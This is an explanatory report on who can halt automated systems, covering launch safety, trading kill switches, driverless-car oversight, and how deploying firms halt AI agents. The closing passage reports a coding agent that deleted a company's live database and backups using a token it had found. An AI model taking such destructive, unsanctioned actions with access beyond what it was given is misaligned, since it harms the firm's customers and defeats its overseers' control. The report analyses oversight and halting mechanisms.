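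The Space Force automated launch safety mainly to launch more often, though automation also speeds up decisions that an officer may have only seconds to make. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*, the Eastern Range's commander estimated that a launch needed about 16 range systems with a human officer and about five with an autonomous safety system. Preparing the equipment for each launch delayed the next, and salt water and burrowing animals kept damaging it. The command expected to free 13 staff once every company had switched. The Eastern Range was supporting more than 100 launches a year by 2025, according to Air Force Times' *How the Space Force guaranteed a safe Artemis II launch* (2026), though automation was not the only reason.

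The same commander said that his range had once been "the range of the 'No'", which was workable when it launched four or five rockets a year. Even a safety authority that doesn't seek profit can come under pressure to keep up the pace of launches.

People still set the rules that the computer follows. For government and test launches, the range's safety office supplies the mission data load, a file containing the mission rules and the criteria for terminating the flight. The range commander or a delegate approves the rules. The commander also approves them for commercial flights that use the range's safety services. For other commercial flights, the company works out the limits and describes them in its licence application, and the FAA decides whether to accept them.

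A government representative monitors the autonomous system until the countdown reaches zero and can call for a hold over a voice link to the company. After that, people on the ground follow the flight mainly to report on it and direct any emergency response. Space Systems Command considers a display delay of less than five seconds adequate for them on most launches, compared with a quarter of a second for an officer who has to decide whether to destroy the vehicle. The company later gives the safety office its recorded data so the office can check how the system performed.

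The outsider therefore now approves the rules before launch instead of deciding during the flight whether to destroy the rocket. The computer acts as soon as a rule is broken, and because it uses sensors on the rocket, it would not have been affected by the faulty ground equipment that ended Electron's flight. But an officer could act on behaviour that looked wrong before it broke any numerical limit, while the computer can respond only to situations its rules cover. This trade-off seems reasonable for rockets because engineers can calculate where debris will fall. It would be harder to justify where nobody can describe dangerous actions in advance.

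### Starship, 20 April 2023

SpaceX's first test of its complete Starship rocket showed that an automatic decision does not guarantee a quick halt. After lift-off from Boca Chica, Texas, the rocket left its expected path, and the autonomous system issued a destruct command. In a letter to SpaceX, the FAA wrote that the rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay". MyRGV, a Texas news site, reported that the breakup came four minutes into the launch.

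The letter gives neither the length of the delay nor its cause. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the delay was nearly a minute (Fortune, 2023). At three kilometres a second, the speed in the earlier example, the impact point would move up to 180 kilometres in that time instead of six. Starship's actual impact point may have moved much less, but underestimating the delay by that much could make a carefully drawn limit useless.

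The detection and the decision appear to have worked, so most of the delay came in carrying out the command. Without a published cause, we cannot tell whether a human officer would have done better. If the explosive charges were too slow to break up the rocket, a human officer would have had to wait too.

SpaceX conducted the investigation under FAA oversight, with NASA and the NTSB as official observers. Its report listed 63 corrective actions, including a stronger launch pad, changes to prevent leaks and fires, and further analysis and testing of the autonomous safety system. The FAA accepted the report in September 2023 but did not yet allow another flight. The licence had covered only one launch, so SpaceX had to apply for a modification and show that it had carried out the corrective actions. According to SpaceNews, the FAA required SpaceX to complete every action that affected public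 safety, and SpaceX said that it had made the termination system more reliable.

These restart conditions gave the FAA, a public authority, firm control over the next flight, even though it had no part in the decision to destroy the first. They did not require SpaceX to prove that the next rocket would succeed. The second Starship also exploded, in November 2023, and Fortune (2024) reported that the FAA ordered 17 more corrective actions before a third attempt.

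## Automated trading: brokers and exchanges that must be able to cut off an algorithm

A broker that connects a customer's trading program to a stock exchange is legally responsible for every order the program sends, even if the broker did not write the program and does not know its strategy. US rules require the broker to check each order automatically and reject any that breaks preset limits. European rules also require both the trading firm and the exchange to be able to cancel orders already waiting in the market. Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 were subject to rules of this kind, but each lost heavily before anyone stopped its programs.

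### Why the broker answers for its customer's program

Only members and subscribers can trade directly on a US exchange or similar trading system. A hedge fund that is neither sends its orders under a broker's market participant identifier, a code the exchange uses to identify which member is trading. This is like the heating supplier lending its credential to another company's agent.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. Under an arrangement called sponsored access, customers had saved time by sending orders straight to the exchange, bypassing their broker's systems. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which gives the SEC's reasons for the rule, reports that some brokers applied no checks to these orders, so they might not know what customers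 were trading in their name and could not stop it. Other brokers relied on the customer's assurance that it had its own controls.

Brokers were already responsible for all trading under their identifiers. The SEC argued that they should control the checks too, because a broker takes on the immediate financial risk of every order, and its failure could endanger other firms. A customer in charge of its own limits would in effect be "policing itself". In its comments on the proposal, the New York Stock Exchange said that an exchange needs one party to hold responsible for each order and cannot investigate who is behind it.

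The SEC also gave an example of how quickly a faulty program could do damage. Suppose it repeats an order for 300 shares at $20 a thousand times a second, and nobody notices for two minutes:

*1,000 orders per second × 120 seconds × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million*

As with the supplier's wrong addresses, the harm depends on how fast the errors occur and how long it takes to stop them. At this rate, even a one-minute response would be too slow, so the SEC wanted the checks done before orders reached the market.

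### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's controls to be reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer over its credit limit or the broker over the limit for its own trading. They must also be reasonably designed to reject orders that look like mistakes because the price or size is implausible or the order duplicates another. The SEC gives the example of a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. The broker must also block trades that the customer may not legally make and immediately report each completed trade to its surveillance staff.

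The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) lets brokers set the limits using reasonable business judgement, but a broker must be able to show why it chose an amount and how that amount limits the possible loss. The broker must count orders that have not yet resulted in a trade, since a program can send thousands before the first results come back. If a broker splits a $1 million limit equally among five exchanges, it may allow $200,000 on each, and the customer cannot move an unused amount from one exchange to another.

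These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Only its own staff may raise a customer's limit during the day, and the SEC's staff applied this even to customers in the same corporate group. The broker may use software from an exchange or another outside supplier, but not from the customer, and it must examine the software instead of taking the supplier's word for it. The one exception is that the broker may assign some legal checks, such as surveillance for market manipulation, by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final client better. It may not assign the financial limits, and it remains responsible for the checks it has assigned.

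Customers had reason to dislike this arrangement because their trades can reveal their strategies to a broker that may also trade for itself. The SEC expects brokers to restrict this information to compliance staff, and a broker that fails to protect it may break securities law.

The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the review took place and that the controls comply with the rule.

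The rule gives the same party both the means and the authority to halt, which avoids the mismatch that Perez describes. It also lets a broker stop a program it does not understand, because the broker only has to compare prices, quantities and totals with fixed limits. Few of an AI agent's actions are as easy to check. The service holding the heating supplier's records could limit the number of edits per hour, but no numerical limit would distinguish a landlord's correct address from a wrong one.

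### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its SMARS order router split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

On 27 July 2012, Knight began installing new software on the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. A technician missed one server, and no one checked the work. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending small orders once they added up to the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered this stop without retesting the function. The new software reused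 the switch that had once activated Power Peg.

**8:01 a.m.** Some customers' orders for pre-market trading reached the router, and an internal system began emailing staff the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

**9:30 a.m.** The market opened. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending small orders for each customer order even after that order had been filled, because the part of Knight's system that recorded orders as complete did not send that information to the router.

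Shortly after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing connected that limit to the router. The monitoring tool did not display limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new position came from.

Technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In an attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers also still had Power Peg, and new customer orders now activated it there.

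Knight stopped the orders at about 10:15 a.m., after roughly 45 minutes. From 212 customer orders, the router had produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of unintended net sales. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

*$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute, or about $170,000 per second*

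This is an average, and Knight's final loss also depended on the prices at which it closed the positions after the router stopped. The positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute. At that pace, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. If the limit had stopped the router, and Knight had lost the same proportion of a $2 million position as it did of its total positions, it would have lost about $140,000. A real control would have let some more orders through before it took effect, but even ten seconds of trading at the average pace would have cost less than $2 million.

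Staff had noticed the problem soon after the market opened, so most of the delay came from deciding what to do. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The engineers were trying to repair the router when it would have been better to disconnect it first, which they could have done without knowing what was wrong.

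Most of the market access rule had applied to Knight for a year by then. Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certification in March 2012, but because of a drafting error it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC found the certification defective, but better wording would probably have made no difference, because the chief executive believed that the controls complied and the reviews supporting the certification had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. After a mistake with test data cost Knight nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, the firm had corrected the system involved without checking whether others had similar weaknesses.

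In what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule, Knight agreed to pay $12 million and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss was a far stronger reason for brokers to improve their controls. But Knight was both the broker and the owner of the faulty program, and the rule did not provide for a second broker to check its orders.

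### The European power to cancel orders

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to stop orders that get past the first checks. Under its *Article 12 Kill functionality*, a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, including those from its clients, on every exchange to which it is connected. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so it can stop one faulty algorithm without stopping everything else.

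The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, considers the power to cut off an algorithm essential to risk management and orderly markets (*Kill functionality*, 2017). CQG's help page *Emergency Controls* shows how this works in one supplier's trading software. A user can cancel all waiting orders from one algorithm, trader, account or customer, or only the buy orders. The software asks for confirmation, which takes a few seconds but makes it less likely that someone cancels the wrong firm's orders.

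A firm that gives clients direct access to a market has a role similar to the American broker's. Article 21 of the same regulation requires the firm to monitor the orders clients send under its trading code and to be able to block or cancel those orders automatically.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges and other trading venues to limit how many orders each member can send per second, and to be able to suspend a member or an individual trader. They must also be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks because its own system cannot cancel them, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or if the venue or a regulator has suspended the member.

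Either a trading firm or the exchange can stop the firm's trading, and neither can make the other continue, just as either an airline captain or a dispatcher can stop a flight before departure. The firm can cancel its own orders even if the exchange sees no reason to stop. The exchange can suspend the firm on its own initiative and then cancel its orders, even if the firm insists that its program is working properly. The regulation does not require the firm's consent, but the firm can object afterwards through dispute procedures that the exchange must publish. A regulator, or the clearing member that guarantees the firm's trades, can also ask the exchange to suspend the firm.

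An exchange can stop a firm only on the exchange's own market, while the firm can cancel its orders on every market. Neither can use these powers to undo a completed trade. The regulation requires exchanges to be able to cancel trades if their own trading systems or volatility controls malfunction. If a member makes a mistake, whether the trade is cancelled depends on the exchange's published policy.

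### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The United Kingdom kept these regulations after leaving the EU, and Citigroup's London trading firm was subject to them when one of its traders made a very large typing error. Two UK regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises market conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of major firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give much the same account of that morning.

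The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. At 8:54, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. Another field, which multiplied the units by the index price, should have exposed the mistake. But the price feed was down and the system used minus one as the price, so the field showed minus 58 million, which looked right to the trader.

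At 8:56, a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could not override 65 of them but dismissed the rest with one click. A final window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders then went to an algorithm that would sell the shares gradually over the day.

| What happened | Number of orders | Value |
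|---|---:|---:|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Fixed limits in the order system blocked orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithm's system rejected orders because data were missing or markets were closed | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remained active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
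| Exchanges completed sales before the cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup sold only 0.3% of the basket by value, but that $1.4 billion was 24 times what the trader had intended to sell. The figure stayed that low partly because Citigroup was selling gradually, which it had chosen to do to get a good price, not as a safeguard. With the same controls, a program that sold everything as fast as possible could have done far more damage.

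Selling began at 8:56:40. At 9:07, the trader saw a large and growing short position on a risk display and went back to find the mistake. The trader tried several times to cancel the order and succeeded at 9:10:30, almost 14 minutes after selling began and three and a half minutes after noticing the problem. If the algorithm sold at a steady pace, about $350 million of the sales took place in those last three and a half minutes. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

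None of the people assigned to watch the algorithm stopped it. The staff who normally monitored such orders were on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48. Within six seconds of the start, the second desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. When the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and read the news to find out why. They could also have released suspended orders to the market, which would have put many more shares on sale. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts. That team emailed the second desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

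The exchanges were even less able to recognise the error. The sales took place in 13 countries, and the algorithm sent only small slices of each order to the market, so nobody outside Citigroup could see the full size of the basket. An exchange's power to suspend a member is of little use when the member's orders look normal on that exchange.

According to the regulators, the most important missing control was a fixed limit on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had only a warning that traders could override. Another control suspended sales of a share when its price moved too far. Citigroup had relaxed the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. The firm had also tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them.

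The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly told Citigroup since 2018 that its trading controls were poor. It also found that traders on other desks had changed a maximum-value limit 985 times in about a year without the required approval. A preset limit gives little protection if the people it is meant to restrain can change it.

In May 2024, the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. Neither fine was for breaching the kill functionality rule, even though cancellation had taken several attempts. Within two weeks of the error, the firm had restored the 5% threshold and introduced a $4 billion limit on baskets. That limit would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but it is almost 70 times the sale the trader had intended, so other controls would have to stop smaller mistakes.

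### Who pays for stopping a sound strategy

The least harmful wrongful halt in trading is a rejected order that the customer can correct and resend. Several firms that commented on the US rule worried that brokers would wrongly reject orders, especially by mistaking them for duplicates. The SEC replied that controls need only be "reasonably designed" and that a broker should consider the customer's usual trading pattern.

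It also allowed for programs that place many orders when only a few are likely to be executed. Suppose a fund with a $1 million limit has $10 million of orders waiting, and its past trading suggests that 5% will be executed. A broker that counted the orders in full would cut the fund off. If the broker's risk model justifies the discount, the broker may count them as $500,000 and let the fund continue, but it must then monitor whether the model remains accurate.

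A halt in the middle of a strategy can cost much more. Suppose a fund buys $10 million of bank shares and plans to sell $10 million of other bank shares at the same time, so that a general fall in bank shares will hardly affect it. The purchases go through, but the broker wrongly suspects a fault and cancels the sales. The fund now owns $10 million of shares without the planned protection, and a 2% fall in their price would cost it $200,000.

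The Prudential Regulation Authority's notice describes a similar incident at Citigroup in May 2018. To transfer a client's holding from another bank, Citigroup had to buy and sell about 3.5 million shares of one company at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Monitoring staff noticed only the failed purchase, so they split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, in time for the closing auction. They discovered the rejected sale after the auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange had applied its limit correctly, but the two original orders would have offset each other, and most of the fault lay with Citigroup for resubmitting only the purchase.

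Citigroup bore that loss itself. In the hypothetical case, the fund would bear the loss at first because it owns the shares. Rule 15c3-5 does not require a broker to compensate a customer for a mistaken rejection, and the European regulation requires exchanges to have dispute procedures but does not specify who should pay. The fund's chances of recovering the $200,000 would therefore depend mainly on its contract, which the broker probably wrote to protect itself. If the fund cannot cover its losses, the broker may have to bear some of them.

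These rules largely remove the disincentive to halt that Vermeer described for data centres. A broker that lets a faulty program run can lose its own money and pay a penalty, while one that stops a sound program may lose only a customer. That could make brokers too quick to halt programs, though competition for customers who dislike interruptions discourages this.

A broker could reduce the cost of its mistakes by continuing to accept orders that shrink a suspended customer's positions while rejecting any that enlarge them. The fund in the example could then at least sell the bank shares it had just bought. But the broker would need to know what the fund holds elsewhere, since selling to close a position with one broker may leave a larger position with another unprotected.

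## Driverless cars: remote staff, police and regulators

A driverless taxi in California can stop itself, and three groups of people can also stop it: the company's remote staff, emergency officials such as police officers and firefighters, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the company. A wrong stop can be more serious than a broker wrongly rejecting an order, because the customer can usually send the order again. Waymo taxis that stopped in the wrong place blocked an ambulance in San Francisco in December 2025, and a Cruise taxi injured someone there in October 2023 when it moved to a better spot after stopping.

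### Who can stop the car, and how fast

| Who | What they see | What they can order | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's software | The street, through its sensors, and its own faults | Braking, pulling over or stopping in the lane | At once |
| Remote staff | What the car transmits, such as its location and status | A stop, a new route, or an answer to the car's question | Within 30 seconds when an emergency official calls; no fixed time when the car asks |
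| Police, firefighters and dispatchers | The scene itself, or the emergency calls about it | That one car move or stay put, or that a whole fleet leave an area | Two minutes for the company to instruct its fleet |
| DMV | Company reports, police notices and complaints | Fewer cars, hours or streets, or no service at all | At once for an imminent hazard; otherwise 30 days' notice of a suspension |

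The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of its testing rules, defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. This is the car's version of a safe state, which the software can bring about alone or remote staff can command.

Remote staff usually advise the car rather than drive it. The same draft distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives the car information or a revised goal, from a remote driver, who steers, brakes and accelerates in real time and needs the right class of driving licence. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, employs "fleet response" agents who answer questions from the car's software, according to a news report on LexisNexis. An agent might confirm that a traffic signal is out while the software continues to control the car.

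This division of labour makes a slow or broken connection less dangerous than it would be with a remote driver. But help normally begins when the car sends a request. If the software misinterprets a situation without detecting any uncertainty, it sends no request, and the assistant may have no reason to look.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, the cars sometimes request confirmation from a person that they are making the safest choice. The power cut caused a surge of these requests, and the backlog left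 cars waiting in the road. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also failed, which may have made the delays worse.

A hypothetical fleet shows how quickly this kind of help can run out. Suppose 1,500 taxis are on the road, 40 assistants are on duty and each question takes one minute to answer. On an ordinary evening, each car asks one question an hour. That makes 25 a minute across the fleet, and the assistants have time to spare. In a power cut, each car can drive for only five minutes before another dark signal prompts a question. Without any waiting, the fleet would ask 300 questions a minute, but the assistants can still answer only 40. Soon most of the cars are in the queue:

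*time between answers for one car = 1,500 cars ÷ 40 answers a minute = 37.5 minutes*

Each car drives for five minutes, then blocks the road for 32.5. Doubling the staff from 40 to 80 assistants would still leave it standing for almost 14 minutes at a time. If the software instead asked one question for every 50 minutes of driving, the fleet would ask at most 30 a minute, which 40 assistants could handle.

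Waymo chose the second remedy. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment. After the power cut, it began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This shortens the queue by removing a human check. That seems reasonable for dark signals, because the software already has a rule for them, but it would help much less after an earthquake, when many of the cars' requests would involve new situations. A firm whose AI agents all pause for approval when a shared service fails would have the same problem.

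The queue was only part of the problem, because some of the taxis were also blocking others, as a commentary from Stanford CIS pointed out. A remote assistant who handles one car at a time can answer its request correctly and still leave it stuck behind another, so somebody has to see the whole street and decide which car should move first.

San Francisco officials could see what was happening on the streets but had trouble reaching Waymo. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's emergency management department, testified that her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, a figure that also appears in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The SFCTA attributes a 40-minute ambulance delay to the stalled cars and counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a taxi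 by hand.

The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually phoned one of Waymo's chief executives and asked for the cars to be removed immediately, according to an article on Lightsource. Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. The company confirmed that its co-chief executive had been in contact with Lurie (Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*), but it is unclear whether the call caused the pause. A phone call between a mayor and a chief executive is a poor substitute for a procedure, because it depends on both of them being available.

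Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The company had the means and authority to do that, but it seems to have lacked a trigger, such as a rule that no new trips start once the average wait for an assistant passes two minutes. Staff could have applied such a rule without judging the cause of the power cut.

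### Emergency orders and police notices

California had already passed a law, AB 1777, in 2024 that gave emergency officials more control over driverless fleets, but the detailed duties were not yet in force when the lights went out. The DMV adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Under the adopted text, the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that runs light driverless vehicles must certify that:

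- it staffs a dedicated emergency line whenever a car is on a public road, and someone who knows the car's situation answers within 30 seconds;
- an official standing beside a car can reach remote staff through its voice link, also within 30 seconds;
- remote staff can immobilize the car, make it move as the official directs, or let the official move it;
- it will direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency geofencing message, which identifies the area and the initial duration of the order.

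The dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes, 106 times the new limit. The limit applies at all hours, with no exception for disasters. But the company certifies its own compliance, and the rules do not specifically require a test with the whole fleet stalled and the telephone network failing. After the power cut, Koopman argued that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)).

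The power to clear an area is unusually broad. Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* lets emergency dispatchers and police officers, among others, send the message by ordinary means of communication and identify the place by a street address or junction. There must be an emergency, but the official does not have to show that the cars have done anything wrong, and the company has no right to refuse. A dispatcher in San Francisco could now do what the mayor had to request by phone. The city has to prepare in advance, however, because a company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to supply the necessary information after an official asks to start using the system.

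The adopted regulation is weaker than the California DMV's announcement of it. The department announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that cars inside the area must leave and no others may enter. The regulation requires the company to issue that direction to its cars within two minutes, but sets no deadline for the cars to obey it. An earlier draft would have banned driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency lifted the order. The department removed that wording after companies and others commented, because it went beyond the statute (the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*).

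One practical reason for the weaker wording is that a taxi trapped behind a fire engine cannot leave, even if the company promptly tells it to. But a car travelling at 25 miles an hour covers more than 0.8 miles in two minutes, so it could enter the area before the instruction reached it. The department can still restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars violate an order.

Police officers also gained a way to report traffic violations. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno watched a driverless car make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Since July 2026, an officer can issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the company. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked it for priority review because the car appeared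 to be driving dangerously.

The regulation attaches no fine to the notice, despite headlines about citations. The notice is mainly useful as evidence, because it gives the department an account of the car's behaviour from someone outside the company. The department can then demand sensor data and video. The lack of such an account had mattered a great deal in the Cruise case.

### Cruise, 2 October 2023

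At about half past nine that evening, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over. The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to roughly seven miles an hour, before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries.

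Pulling over is usually the right thing to do after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another. California's adopted rules still require a company to describe how a failing car will move a safe distance from the active lanes "to the extent practicable". In this case, the car was in a safe state when it first stopped, and pulling over did the harm. To prevent that, the software would have needed to detect that a person was under the car, or to follow a rule to stay still after hitting anyone until somebody had checked. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how the software responded after a crash.

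The second movement took a few seconds, so no outside overseer could have prevented it. Even an assistant who met California's current 30-second limit would have been too late. The missing safeguard was technical, and in his review of AI incidents, Perez found that this was true of most physical harms.

The next day, Cruise staff met DMV officials and showed them a video of the crash. The DMV later said the video had ended at the first stop, while Cruise said it had played the whole recording. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that the staff had meant to rely on the video to show what had happened, but that a poor internet connection had interfered with it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in the meeting, although more than 100 of its employees already knew about it. The firm found poor leadership and an adversarial attitude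 towards regulators, but no evidence that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

The DMV says it learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Until then, Cruise's taxis could keep carrying passengers with the software that had caused the dragging. The order applied only in California, but Cruise stopped its driverless cars elsewhere two days later.

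The penalties followed in 2024, and all of them concerned what Cruise had reported:

- The California Public Utilities Commission, which separately licenses paid passenger services, imposed a penalty of $112,500.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, obtained $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports.
- The Justice Department obtained a $500,000 criminal fine, under an agreement in which Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

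The penalties came to about $2.1 million in total. The halt was much more expensive. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. If Cruise had given a candid account on 3 October, the department might still have suspended it, but probably for less time, because the department would have had only a software fault to deal with and would not have lost trust in the company.

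### What the regulator can find out

The DMV learns about a driverless car's behaviour afterwards, unlike an airline dispatcher or a range safety officer, who follows a vehicle while it moves. Much of the DMV's information comes from the company whose permit is at stake. In the Cruise case, the company held the best evidence of the second movement, which was the car's own recording.

The 2026 rules reduce this dependence somewhat. The department can send a company a preliminary information notice based on a credible report from another agency or the public, or on material from a public website, and can shorten the deadline for a reply if it suspects an imminent hazard. It can then ask for details of every incident of the same type, including video and the software version involved. The department can suspend a company after 30 days' notice if the company does not reply or replies misleadingly,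 and immediately if it misrepresents safety information. Companies must also file quarterly reports on cars that became immobilized. After the power cut, Waymo had declined to disclose how many of its taxis had stalled, or when (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)).

The rules require the car's data recorder to store sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision but set no minimum period afterwards. A recorder that met only this minimum would have captured the Cruise car's approach and braking, but not necessarily the dragging that followed. The department can ask for anything else the company has kept, but it would first need to know that there was something to ask about.

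The department also has more options. It can cut the number of cars, limit their hours or streets, or require a person on board, and it can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The January draft defined an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The same test now applies to immediate suspensions based on how the cars perform, replacing a simpler finding that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation", the wording the department had used against Cruise. The new test is probably harder to meet, but the department may be willing to act earlier now that it can order a partial halt.

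A company that receives an immediate order can request a hearing within five days, and the department must hold it within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime, and a suspended company has to show why the suspension should not continue. An ordinary suspension, by contrast, is delayed if the company requests a hearing in time and the department has not decided by the date the order is due to begin. In both cases the hearing officer comes from the department itself, which makes the review quick but not independent.

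To restart, the company must describe how it has dealt with the problem, and the department must lift the order once it is satisfied. The rules do not require an outside expert to test the repair. This looks like an omission after the Cruise case, because the restart again depends largely on the company's account of its own cars.

### The British division of duties

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 splits responsibility for a driverless taxi between two roles. The authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives. If nobody on board could take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and is responsible for detecting and responding to problems. One company may hold both roles.

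Under this scheme, the self-driving entity would have been responsible for the dragging in San Francisco, because its software made the car pull over, and the operator for the unanswered hotline during the power cut. Responsibility for the stalled taxis is harder to assign. The entity's software sent more questions than the operator had staff to answer, so each could blame the other. If one company held both roles, as Waymo in effect does in California, the government could act without settling that dispute, but it would lose a second firm with a reason to report the first one's mistakes.

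The Act addresses the evidence problem directly by making it an offence for either company to give false safety information or withhold information relevant to safety. It also provides for government inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes, not to assign blame. Inspectors with their own right to examine a car and its data would have helped the DMV in October 2023, when it had to rely on a video call.

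Most of this scheme depends on further regulations. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and as of June 2025 the government planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the division between entity and operator does not yet apply to any commercial service in late 2026. The government brought forward a separate permit scheme so that pilot services without a safety driver could begin in spring 2026. A taxi-like service needs a national permit and the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, so a British city can refuse a fleet before it arrives. San Francisco has no such power because California's state agencies issue the permits.

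## Firms that deploy agents and companies that supply the models

Most AI agents don't need permits like the ones Waymo's taxis need, so halting them is mainly up to the firm that deployed them and the company that supplies the model. The deploying firm knows what its agent is supposed to do and can cut it off within seconds, provided it has built the controls outside the agent before the run begins. The model provider can refuse to serve a customer without anyone's permission, but it sees only the text that goes into and out of its model.

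### Nine seconds and three minutes

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In late April 2026, it was using a coding agent that ran in the programming tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”*, the agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. The volume held the live customer database and its recent backups. The agent used a token it had found, which permitted more than PocketOS had realised. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote that the deletion took one request and nine seconds.

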